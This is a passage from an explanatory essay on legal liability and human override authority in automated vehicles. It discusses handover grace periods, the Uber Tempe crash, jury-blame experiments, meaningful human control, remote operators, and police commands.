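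The harder part of the scheme concerns cars in which a person and a computer share the work. Widen and Koopman sort automated driving by mode of operation instead of by SAE level. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, a podcast episode, they explain who would answer in each:

| Mode | What the person does | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A trained test driver oversees an unfinished system | The company |
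| Autonomous | Nothing | The manufacturer |
| Supervisory | Backs up a system that steers | Depends on the transition rules |
| Conventional | Steers | The person |

Supervisory mode covers both Level 2 and Level 3. Under the rules in Koopman's summary, the car must monitor the person effectively, and the person must intervene when they can reasonably be expected to know to do so. What monitoring has to achieve depends on what the car lets people do. If the car lets them watch films, for example, it must allow for the time they need to return their attention to driving.

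For part of the transition from computer to human control, the human driver "cannot have contributory negligence or comparative fault as a matter of law", according to the proposal's abstract. Both doctrines apply when an injured person was also careless. Comparative fault reduces that person's compensation in proportion to their share of the fault, while contributory negligence, which survives in a handful of states, can eliminate it. "As a matter of law" means that the judge decides the point, not the jury.

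The scheme also protects other people. Widen and Koopman worry that the complexity of these interactions could become an "overbroad liability shield", letting a manufacturer answer every claim by pointing to something the human might have done. Fixed rules on when the human can be at fault limit that defence.

*Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, an August 2023 commentary in Jurist, discusses the length of the grace period. The obvious candidate is the ten seconds in Regulation 157, but the commentary considers whether that will always be enough. It gives the example of a car that has put the person in an "untenable or unrecoverable position" by the time it issues the takeover request.

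A grace period of fixed length would work badly in that case. For example, the system might drive up a motorway exit ramp in the wrong direction, join the traffic and then ask the commuter to take over. Eleven seconds later, the grace period would be over but she would still be facing oncoming cars. The rule in the 2019 comment works better here because it protects her until the danger has passed. Under Widen and Koopman's scheme, she would have to rely on ordinary negligence law once the period ended. That law may well protect her, since losing an immunity does not make a person negligent, but she would have to argue her case to a jury.

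### The same crash under each rule

This table applies the rules to the handover at 60 metres, assuming the commuter had been using a Level 3 feature as its maker intended.

| Rule | If she brakes after half a second | If she does nothing before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Model act, definition alone | She is the driver | The company is the driver |
| Model act with its comment | The company, if the court follows the comment | The company is the driver |
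| Smith's 2017 draft | The company is the driver | The company is the driver |
| Widen and Koopman | She cannot be at fault; the manufacturer pays if the computer drove negligently | The same |
| Responsible "until disengagement" | The system's responsibility ended 60 m before the crash | The same |

The last rule is Utah's for Level 3 systems, read literally. It performs worst on this example because the system had broken no traffic rule before it disengaged. The system was 60 metres from a blockage, with just enough room to stop. Its one mistake was to disengage, and its responsibility ended at that instant. In the version with late recognition, a court could at least ask whether the system should have slowed down sooner, while it was still responsible.

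Widen and Koopman's scheme protects the commuter, but anyone hurt in the blocked vehicle might still have a difficult claim. The system's behaviour was plainly careless, because no careful driver lets go of the controls in front of an obstacle. But an attentive human who first saw the blockage at 60 metres and took a second to react would have hit it at about 20 m/s, harder than the commuter did. The manufacturer could therefore argue that the system's carelessness made no difference.

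If the blockage was visible for 200 metres, that argument fails, because a careful human would have stopped. If it was not, the injured person would have a better chance with a product liability claim that a reasonably designed system would have braked. This is because a standard modelled on human drivers does not require a system to react faster than a human could, unless courts read "similar circumstances" to include the machine's faster reactions.

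### When the person makes things worse

Drivers sometimes turn a recoverable handover into a crash. Guarino's *A Human Took the Wheel From a Computer and Crashed the Car* describes an early case in San Francisco in which a computer passed control of a Nissan Leaf to its driver, who then ran into an unoccupied Prius. The public account gave too few details to establish whether the transfer contributed to the crash.

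Warner Norcross + Judd expects lawsuits over people who react too slowly to an unexpected alert or overreact to it. Human factors experts would testify, and the jury would decide whether the person's conduct was a foreseeable risk that a better design or warning could have prevented. A clumsy swerve would then count as a predictable consequence of a sudden alarm, not automatically as a separate cause that relieves the manufacturer of liability.

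Suppose the commuter, handed the car at 60 metres, swerves without looking and knocks down a motorcyclist in the next lane. Under the 2019 comment, she has probably enhanced the risk, so the company can stop being the driver before the motorcyclist is hurt. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, she is still inside the grace period and cannot be at fault, so the motorcyclist's claim is against the manufacturer.

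Becoming the driver would not necessarily make her liable. Many jurisdictions have a "sudden emergency doctrine", which Haines describes in the submission to Australia's transport commission as recognizing that people owe others a reduced duty of care in an emergency. Courts do not usually extend that leniency to whoever created the emergency, so the doctrine would help the commuter but not the company. She would still have to raise it in court, perhaps after a prosecutor had charged her.

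A grace period seems the better rule for the first few seconds. The threat of liability can affect how a manufacturer designs its handovers, but it cannot improve a swerve that somebody begins half a second after an alarm. The manufacturer can also spread the cost over every car it sells. The best reason to keep some version of "enhanced" is to hold people liable for outrageous acts, such as accelerating at the motorcyclist in a rage. An exception for deliberate or reckless acts would cover those cases without exposing everyone who panics to liability.

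The person's position is no easier if she sees the danger and does nothing. The Scottish Law Commission, which worked on automated vehicles with its counterpart for England and Wales, consulted on liability for interventions to reduce the risk of an accident and on a possible new offence of failing to avert one. If the law punished both a failed rescue and the failure to attempt one, someone who looked up from a film two seconds before a crash could be at fault whatever she did. The duty to intervene in Koopman's summary avoids the worst of this problem because it applies only when a person could reasonably be expected to know that they should act.

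The insurer AXA's *Venturer Insurance and Legal Report 2018* drew on handover trials in a British research project. It concluded that fault-based negligence law must take account of how hard people find it to respond when a system passes them control.

All of these rules require evidence about what the car was doing before the handover. To apply the worked example to a real crash, an investigator must know when the system first detected the blockage, how hard the car could have braked and when the person first moved. Koopman's testimony proposes requiring companies to collect data proactively after serious events if the computer had been driving at any time in the previous 30 seconds. Without such records, it may be possible to prove only that the person acted late.

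### The Uber crash and its prosecution

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was in autonomous mode with a human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat (Marchant and Bazzi, *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, 2020). Herzberg was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with an autonomous vehicle.

Accounts of the last seconds differ. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, describes a system that handed control to the operator at the last second. Houck, in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, writes that the car detected Herzberg but neither stopped nor alerted the operator. The reconstruction by the National Transportation Safety Board explains how both descriptions arose:

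| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg but does not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | It registers an imminent collision and begins a programmed one-second pause before acting |
| 0.2 seconds | The pause ends, and the system sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez takes the steering wheel, which disengages the system |

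Uber had built in the pause to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. At the braking rate used in the worked example, braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would have removed most of the car's speed before it reached the pedestrian. The alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to be of any use as a warning, because the car was less than 4 metres away.

A test based on control at impact would make Vasquez the driver for the final 35 centimetres, but the case against her rested on what she had done earlier. Her job was to watch the road, and according to the official account she had been looking at a phone, though she said it was one her employer required her to use. Three seconds before the impact, the car was almost 60 metres from Herzberg. An operator who noticed her then and took a second to react would have needed about 45 metres to stop.

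That makes Vasquez's position very different from the commuter's. Nobody had told her she could look away, and a watchful person in her seat would probably have had time to act. Legally, the case resembles a Level 2 crash, although Houck classes the car as Level 3 and Uber described it as Level 4.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than 90 test cars off Arizona's roads. A county prosecutor investigated the company and did not charge it, but in September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to an undesignated felony, which the court can reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completes three years of supervised probation.

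Shortly before her plea, a Tesla owner pleaded no contest in California over deaths caused while Autopilot was engaged. Widen and Koopman note in Jurist that automation was controlling the steering and speed in both crashes, and that neither defendant went to jail. They argue that the prosecutors ignored automation complacency, although it may have softened the sentences. They also warn that the same reasoning could be applied to a Level 3 user. A manufacturer's statement that the user may read a book does not bind a criminal court, which could still hold the user responsible for a failure that happened while the system was driving.

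It is also unclear whether anyone else could be guilty. Widen and Koopman ask whether a manufacturer would be criminally liable if its car ran a red light and killed someone without issuing a takeover request. Under their testing mode, Uber would have been liable for Herzberg's death in a civil claim, whatever the operator was doing. The 2019 act would not have helped, because it excludes testing.

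Smith told the Senate committee this year that a trustworthy company makes things right when its technology fails, explains what went wrong and tells others what it has learned. An operator's guilty plea does none of this, and may make it easier to forget the system's part in a death.

### Whom people blame when both fail

The Uber and Tesla prosecutions might reflect well-considered judgements about two careless people, or they might reflect a general habit of blaming the human. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested the second possibility with five experiments on invented crashes in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*.

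Each participant read about a car with a main driver and a secondary driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. The car killed a pedestrian, and the participants rated blame and causal responsibility on scales up to 100. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both had erred.

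When only one driver made a mistake, the participants blamed that driver, by a margin of 64 points in the first experiment and 58 in the second. Whether it was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, they blamed the person more than the machine:

| Experiment | Participants | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 points |
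| 3 | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

In the third experiment, unlike the first two, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, so every choice caused harm.

The gap arose because a human's presence reduced the machine's blame. When machines filled both roles, participants gave the machine side an average of 68 points. They gave it 57 for the same behaviour when the secondary driver was human. In the second experiment, the manufacturer received 76 points when the car was fully automated and 60 when a machine was the main driver and a human backup also failed.

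Being the last one able to act made little difference to how much blame a driver received. People blamed the secondary driver slightly more in some of the experiments and slightly less in others. This is evidence against the simple explanation that people blame whoever had the final chance to act.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may let manufacturers off too lightly, and that federal rules might therefore regulate these cars better than lawsuits can. The effect went in the same direction in all five experiments, which is good evidence that it exists, but its size is much less certain because the largest sample produced the smallest gap. The participants also read short descriptions, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence, argue with one another and receive instructions from a judge. The Florida jury that blamed the driver more than Tesla fits the pattern, but it may simply have thought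 that he was more careless than Tesla.

Jurors may also lean against the manufacturer. Marchant and Bazzi discuss hindsight bias, overstated safety claims and corporate secrecy as they relate to manufacturers' liability. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that current law already allows for shared responsibility because carmakers have worked hard to win the public's trust in these features. A jury that has seen a carmaker's advertisements may be less forgiving of the company than someone reading a paragraph about an unnamed car.

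None of the five experiments tested a last-moment handover, but their results suggest that a trial of the worked example would depend on whether jurors saw the commuter's half-second delay as a mistake. If they did, both she and the system would have failed, and the system would be blamed less because she was there. If they accepted that nobody could have done better, only the system would have failed, and in stories like that the participants put far more blame on the one that erred. A grace period fixed by statute would take this decision away from the jury, while the 2019 comment leaves it to be made at trial.

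### Blame and a real chance to act

Koopman calls the pattern in the Uber case a "moral crumple zone". AutoVision News reports that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its maker. In Koopman's testimony, the phrase means blaming human drivers for crashes that technical faults started.

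Philosophers have a more general reason for thinking this unfair, that people deserve blame only for what they could understand and control. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) applies this principle to cars. It traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to debates about autonomous weapons, in which scientists and campaigners wanted humans to keep control of decisions about attacks and so remain morally responsible for them.

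Calvert and colleagues distinguish operational control, the ability to work the steering and brakes, from meaningful control, which people may lack in an emergency even when they can reach the pedals. They cite takeover times from 2 to 26 seconds and conclude that a manufacturer or a law can assign responsibility to somebody who cannot reasonably be expected to bear it.

They use two conditions for meaningful control, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018:

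- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to relevant human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anybody.
- Tracing: at least one human in the system's design or operation understands what it can do, and understands that they may have to answer for what it does.

The handover at 60 metres fails the first condition, because the car did not brake even though everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to want it to. The commuter is a poor candidate for meeting the second. She knew that she might have to take over, but not that the system would give up control at the one moment when only it could stop the car. The people who decided what the system should do near an obstacle, or who approved the system without finding out what it would do there, are better candidates.

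Calvert and colleagues draw a parallel with aviation. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor data reached a new automatic control system. The pilots did not know the aircraft had this system. They had operational control but could hardly have understood what they were controlling.

One limit of this argument is that it could be hard to find any one person at a large company who meets the tracing condition, since hundreds may have worked on the software. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci call the resulting risk that nobody can fairly be blamed a "culpability gap". The gap matters little for compensation, because a company can pay without any individual being at fault, as German vehicle keepers already do. It matters more in criminal law, where the temptation to blame whoever was in the driver's seat is strongest.

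A defender of Level 3 can also answer that people are often to blame for things they could not control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to brake for a child, but the law still blames him because he drove drunk. A fallback user who falls asleep has likewise made herself unable to respond, after agreeing to stay ready.

The reply works only if readiness would have made a difference. Suppose the commuter had been asleep when the system gave up control at 60 metres. She had broken her agreement, but an alert person would have crashed too, so her sleep did not cause the crash, though it may have made it worse. If the system had given her ten seconds' notice and kept driving during that time, an alert person would probably have taken over safely, and it would make sense to blame her for sleeping. Vasquez's case is closer to this second case, though automation complacency counts in her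 favour.

The "alert person" in this test should be realistic. Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018), in *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, found that a newly licensed European driver has to master 128 skills, 254 rules and 64 kinds of behaviour for unfamiliar situations. At Level 3 the system takes over nearly all the driving skills, yet under the definition the person is still expected to perform in an emergency as if they had been driving by hand, which Heikoop and Hagenzieker call misplaced. If a court asked what a driver already steering and watching the road would have done at 60 metres, it would be holding the commuter to a standard that the system had just made impossible for her to meet.

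## Whether a human command must be obeyed at once, and whose counts

The rules on blame assume that a person can end automated driving when she decides to. Under the model act of 2019, her deliberate act ends the company's time as the driver, but the definition does not require the car to give up control at that instant. Suppose the commuter takes the wheel during a lane change and the system keeps steering for two more seconds to finish it. The Uniform Law Commission writes in its comment that a person "initiates" the termination through a command or other deliberate act. The word suggests that the command only begins the process, so the company would remain the driver until the system stopped steering. That is also fairer, since otherwise she would be responsible for two seconds of steering that she had asked the system to stop.

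### What J3016 permits

In J3016's table of roles, a Level 2 or Level 3 system "disengages immediately" when the person asks, while a Level 4 or Level 5 system "may delay" disengaging. SAE International says a delay can smooth the transition to the driver or prevent a hazardous condition. In its examples, a system steering through a tight curve may hand over gradually as the person's steering shows that she is driving again. A system driving in a high-speed convoy with small gaps between the vehicles may leave the convoy first, because people may be unable to drive safely that close together.

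A Level 3 system cannot make the person wait, because it relies on her to catch faults it cannot sense. A Level 4 system does not rely on her, so in theory a delay removes no safeguard. In practice, however, a passenger can feel a fault such as a loose wheel, which the designers may not have planned for. J3016 sets no limit on the delay, so a legislature that borrowed the phrase "may delay" would need to set one and specify which dangers justify a delay.

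Some Level 4 vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals that a passenger could use. J3016 suggests that passengers might instead pull an emergency stop lever. The system would then stop in its path or drive to a safe stop, for example on an adjacent shoulder. It can obey this command fully without handing control to anyone, which avoids most of the difficulties below.

### The case for obeying at once

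Smith's slides on authority quote a rule from the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic: "Drivers shall at all times be able to control their vehicles". Smith's 2017 draft would have a legislature declare automated driving consistent with article 8 of the convention, because the system performs the functions that a driver otherwise performs. If the system is the driver, it satisfies the rule by being able to control the car, and the rule gives the occupant no right to interrupt it, although the wording seems to give the human the last word.

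A better reason for the system to obey at once is that it may be wrong. If it has misread the road, it will probably also misjudge whether it is safe to give up control. The pilots in the second Boeing 737 Max crash, in Ethiopia, had to fight the aircraft's automatic controls. A Waymo taxi drove through a construction zone despite signs and lights that its passenger could see.

Even a short delay in obeying can cause a crash. In the earlier example, the car travels at 67 mph towards a blockage 60 metres ahead. Suppose the system has missed the blockage, but the commuter has seen it and presses the brake. If the car obeys at once, it stops with nearly 4 metres to spare. If it first spends one second checking whether she meant to brake, it hits the blockage at 46 mph.

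People may also be more willing to use automation that they can switch off. But a switch gives real authority only to someone who can use it well. A commuter with half a second to act has very little authority, even with a working brake pedal. Smith lists time, expertise and information under the heading "Spurious Authority", apparently as things a person needs before a formal right to decide means much.

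### The case for a pause

People sometimes give commands by accident, as drivers apparently did when they overrode the steering in some of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Other commands are deliberate but come from someone unfit to drive, such as a passenger who wakes confused or has been drinking. The system may also be in the middle of a manoeuvre that is safe to finish and dangerous to abandon, such as moving into a gap between two lorries. It should not stop steering then just because someone has pressed a button.

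A car can filter out an accidental command, because Regulation 157's tests for a takeover by wheel, pedal or switch take only a moment and need little judgement about the person. A drunk person's command is harder to filter out, because she can pass every one of these tests. Under the 2019 act, she would become the driver and commit an offence as soon as she took over, but the act does not require the car to refuse her.

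Whether a command must be obeyed at once also depends on the kind of command. If the system wrongly delays braking, it can cause the crash that the person was trying to prevent, but wrongly delaying acceleration seldom causes one. J3016 describes a parking feature in which the person stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog runs into the car's path, she releases the button and the car stops at once, which is usually the safest response. The car also stops if she faints and lets go.

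### Katy and Contra Costa

In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, killing a woman. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports preliminary findings that he overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit. It does not determine the probable cause.

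The driver, who was delivering food, told investigators that he had "passed out", according to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. According to the records, the accelerator pedal was fully down within six seconds, the car reached 73 mph, and he never braked. Investigators found searches on his phone for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches would fit a driver pressing the accelerator to speed the system up, but they do not explain why he kept his foot down. He had been charged with manslaughter by early July.

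Because the driver's command always took priority, pressing the accelerator overrode everything else the car could do. A car at 73 mph carries nearly six times the energy of the same car at 30 mph. Capping the car's speed on a residential street would have made the crash less deadly by removing most of that energy, while leaving the driver in charge. A cap has drawbacks, since drivers occasionally need to accelerate out of danger and a car's map can have the wrong speed limit. Neither seems a good reason to allow 73 mph on that road.

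The model act does not cover driver assistance, but if the driver's account is true, the same thing could happen in a car that the act does cover. Pressing the accelerator while losing consciousness is not deliberate, so on the drafters' reading the company would still be the driver of a car doing 73 mph. The company would therefore have a strong incentive to build a car that checks such a command before acting on it.

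On 18 February 2023, a Tesla Model S travelling at about 70 mph hit a fire engine that was blocking a lane at the scene of an earlier crash in Contra Costa County, California. The 31-year-old Tesla driver died. Yeniçağ's *Tesla'dan otopilot davasında sürpriz karar* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report, says that Autopilot had been on for 12 minutes when the car crashed. The driver's family argued that the name "Autopilot" had led him to believe the car could drive itself, while Tesla replied that he had ignored its warnings. The family and Tesla settled in 2026 without Tesla accepting liability.

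Pressing the brake would have switched Autopilot off at once and might have saved the driver, but he gave no command in time. Instant obedience could not help him without something to make him look up, and in Katy it did harm.

Crash records make override look more harmful than it is, because they cannot include the crashes it prevented. When a driver brakes in time for a fire engine that Autopilot has missed, nobody files a report. The Katy case is good evidence that some commands should be checked, but it gives little indication of how often drivers are right when they overrule the system, a figure needed for any general rule on delay.

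### Letting the safer driver keep control

One way to decide is to compare the two drivers. A patent described in RPX's *Autonomous vehicle control assessment and selection* claims a method that works as follows:

1. The car receives a request to switch off an automated feature.
2. It estimates the risk of leaving the feature on, using its sensors' data about the surroundings.
3. It estimates the risk of letting the person drive in the same surroundings, using the same data and settings stored in her driver profile.
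4. It compares the two risks, decides whether to switch the feature off, and shows her the decision.

According to the abstract, control goes to whichever is "the safer driver", and customers whose cars work this way may receive insurance discounts. InsuranceNewsNet's *Patent Issued for Autonomous vehicle control assessment and selection (USPTO 11500377)* (2022) names the insurer State Farm as the holder of a patent with this title. A patent is not evidence that any car on the road behaves this way.

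The method is attractive in a case like Katy, where almost any estimate would have favoured the system. It is weakest when the system is mistaken, because the system estimates its own risk from its own sensors. A car that has not detected a lane closure will rate its driving as safe and reject a command from a passenger who has seen the cones. Stored settings have a similar flaw, because they may record that a driver is careful and has twenty years' experience but will not show that she is drunk tonight unless the car also checks her condition.

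An insurer can reasonably charge less for a car that causes fewer claims, but a discount for drivers who give up the final say over the car also makes everyone who keeps it pay more. This would be hardest on drivers with tight budgets.

Other inventors would adjust how hard it is to take over, without ruling it out. IPIQ, a patent database, summarises one patent in which the force needed to end automated driving rises when the driver is unresponsive, and is also higher just after she has switched the system on. In another, for a car that can start automated driving by itself, less force is needed in the first moments, presumably because the driver never asked for automation. Both seem sensible for their own case, but a driver who changes cars could find that the same push on the wheel ends automated driving in one and does nothing in the other.

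Carmakers are also letting automated systems intervene after a human has taken over. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla is rolling out Automatic Collision Evasion, which can intervene during manual driving. Few people would argue that the driver's commands should have prevailed in an earlier case cited in Smith's slides, the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market, in which a lorry's automatic brakes stopped it while the attacker was at the wheel.

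### Whose command counts

So far the person giving the command has been sitting in the car. Others can also give commands, and the 2019 act treats them differently:

| Who gives the command | What they do | Likely effect on automated operation |
|---|---|---|
| A person at the wheel | Steers, brakes or switches the system off | Ends it |
| A passenger with no controls | Pulls a stop lever | None, because the system drives the car to its stop |
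| A remote assistant | Sketches a path round roadworks | None, because the system follows the path itself |
| A remote driver | Steers from a desk | May end it, according to the comment |
| A police officer | Signals the car to stop | None, because the company must obey as the driver |

J3016 distinguishes the two kinds of remote worker. A remote assistant gives the system advice or a new goal, and the system still does the driving. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. Smith's slides include a puzzle on this point, in which a car stops at a crash site, someone in a monitoring centre sketches a path for it, and the car follows the path using its own sensors. J3016 has almost the same example and classes it as assistance to a Level 4 system.

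Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts opened an inquiry into remote staff in February 2026, writing to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The results appeared on 31 March in *Remote Backseat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In a letter to NHTSA the same day, Markey (2026) wrote that the companies had refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The companies also differed in where these staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay the connection may have.

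Waymo told the inquiry that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. They advise the system and do not control the car. A specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

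Each agent therefore covers about 43 cars. That staffing is enough if the cars rarely need help, but if all 43 needed 30 seconds of help at once, the last would wait more than 20 minutes. The companies withheld their intervention figures, so outsiders cannot tell how close an ordinary day comes to that.

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its taxis directly, according to SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026). Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their “Self-Driving” Cars Actually Need Humans* reports that they may do so at low speeds. The speed limit makes sense because, if the connection lags by half a second, a car moves about 2 metres at 10 mph before the remote driver's braking takes effect, and about 16 metres at 70 mph.

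### The company's own employee

Tesla's arrangement exposes a tension in the 2019 act. Under section 2(4), automated operation ends only when a human "other than the automated-driving provider" terminates it, so a company cannot stop being the driver by its own decision. Yet under the comment, a remote human driver might terminate it, "even one who is working as an agent" of the provider. Since a company can act only through its agents, it is hard to see why its employee should be able to end its role as driver when its computer cannot do so by shutting down.

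One solution is to read the exclusion as covering only the company itself, not its employees, who are separate people. The exclusion would then have almost no effect, because a company is not a human driver. It would matter only if an individual registered as a provider, which the act allows but its qualification requirements make unlikely.

On a more useful reading, the result depends on what the employee does. If she steers the car from her desk, a human is driving it, and the state's ordinary law on drivers can apply to her and her employer. If she only switches the system off, nobody has taken over the driving, so the company remains the driver. This reading gives both the text and the comment some effect, and it prevents a company from escaping its role as driver by having an employee switch the system off a second before impact. Where a remote driver takes over to avoid danger that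 the system caused, the comment's rule on imminent harm should keep the company as the driver, just as it would if an occupant took over.

Smith's 2017 draft avoided the problem by counting remote driving as automated operation, whether the remote driver worked alone or with the system, so the same rules would still apply after an employee took over. Oddly, because the draft made the automated system the exclusive legal driver throughout automated operation, the system would be the legal driver even while a human was steering from a desk. The draft did require remote drivers to hold a driving licence, and a commercial one if they were paid. The 2019 act leaves remote driving out of its scope, so under the reading above, its rules would stop applying to a company whenever its staff took the controls and apply again when they let go.

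### Orders from the police

J3016 treats a police order as part of the traffic conditions. In its example, an officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. The system must take the order into account much as it would the sign, but the officer does not become a remote driver. Legally, the order is addressed to the driver, which under the 2019 act means the company.

California bases its rules on that idea. Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026, lets officers send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer or operator when, for example, a car makes an illegal U-turn or ignores a school bus's stop sign. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the cars must also have equipment that lets police reach a remote operator. The state also sets limits of 30 seconds for answering an emergency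 official's call and two minutes for clearing an area.

These time limits suit a fire that will close a street for hours, but they are too long for an officer who sees a taxi heading for an accident scene. In two minutes, a car at 25 mph covers more than three quarters of a mile. The only command that works for that officer is a raised hand, which the car has to recognise by itself. Waymo's November recall over hand signals concerned this ability.

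Commands can also conflict. If a passenger tells a taxi to stop and an officer waves it on, the officer should prevail, as she would over any driver. The passenger's wish to get out does not excuse blocking an ambulance. Verifying that the person waving is an officer is harder. Sitting in the driver's seat is strong evidence of authority over the car, but a stranger's reflective jacket is very weak evidence, and a message over a network is no evidence unless the company can authenticate it. Markey had a similar concern about overseas staff, that "hostile actors" could turn heavy, fast vehicles into weapons. Any rule that made cars obey outsiders instantly would increase that danger.

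### Reckless interference

A legislature can also let the car obey dangerous commands and punish the people who give them afterwards. Smith's 2017 draft would make it reckless driving to initiate, continue or impede automated operation "in willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons". The clause covers both companies and people, whether or not they were driving. Ordinary reckless-driving law already covers a person who takes the wheel and speeds, but it may not cover a back-seat passenger who grabs the wheel as a joke, or a stranger who jumps in front of a driverless taxi on a fast road to make it brake.

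A person who switches on a motorway feature in a crowded pedestrian street initiates automated operation recklessly. A company that keeps its taxis running although it knows their emergency stop levers do not work could be guilty of recklessly continuing it. The requirement of wanton disregard protects a commuter who overrules the system out of honest fear, even if the system was right.

The clause would not help someone who pressed the wrong pedal or fainted, and a penalty cannot stop a car already traveling at 73 mph. Safety in those cases depends on the car's design. The clause also would not cover a company whose system refuses a sound command because of an ordinary software error, since such an error is not wanton. Someone hurt while the system was evaluating a command would have to rely on negligence or product liability law.
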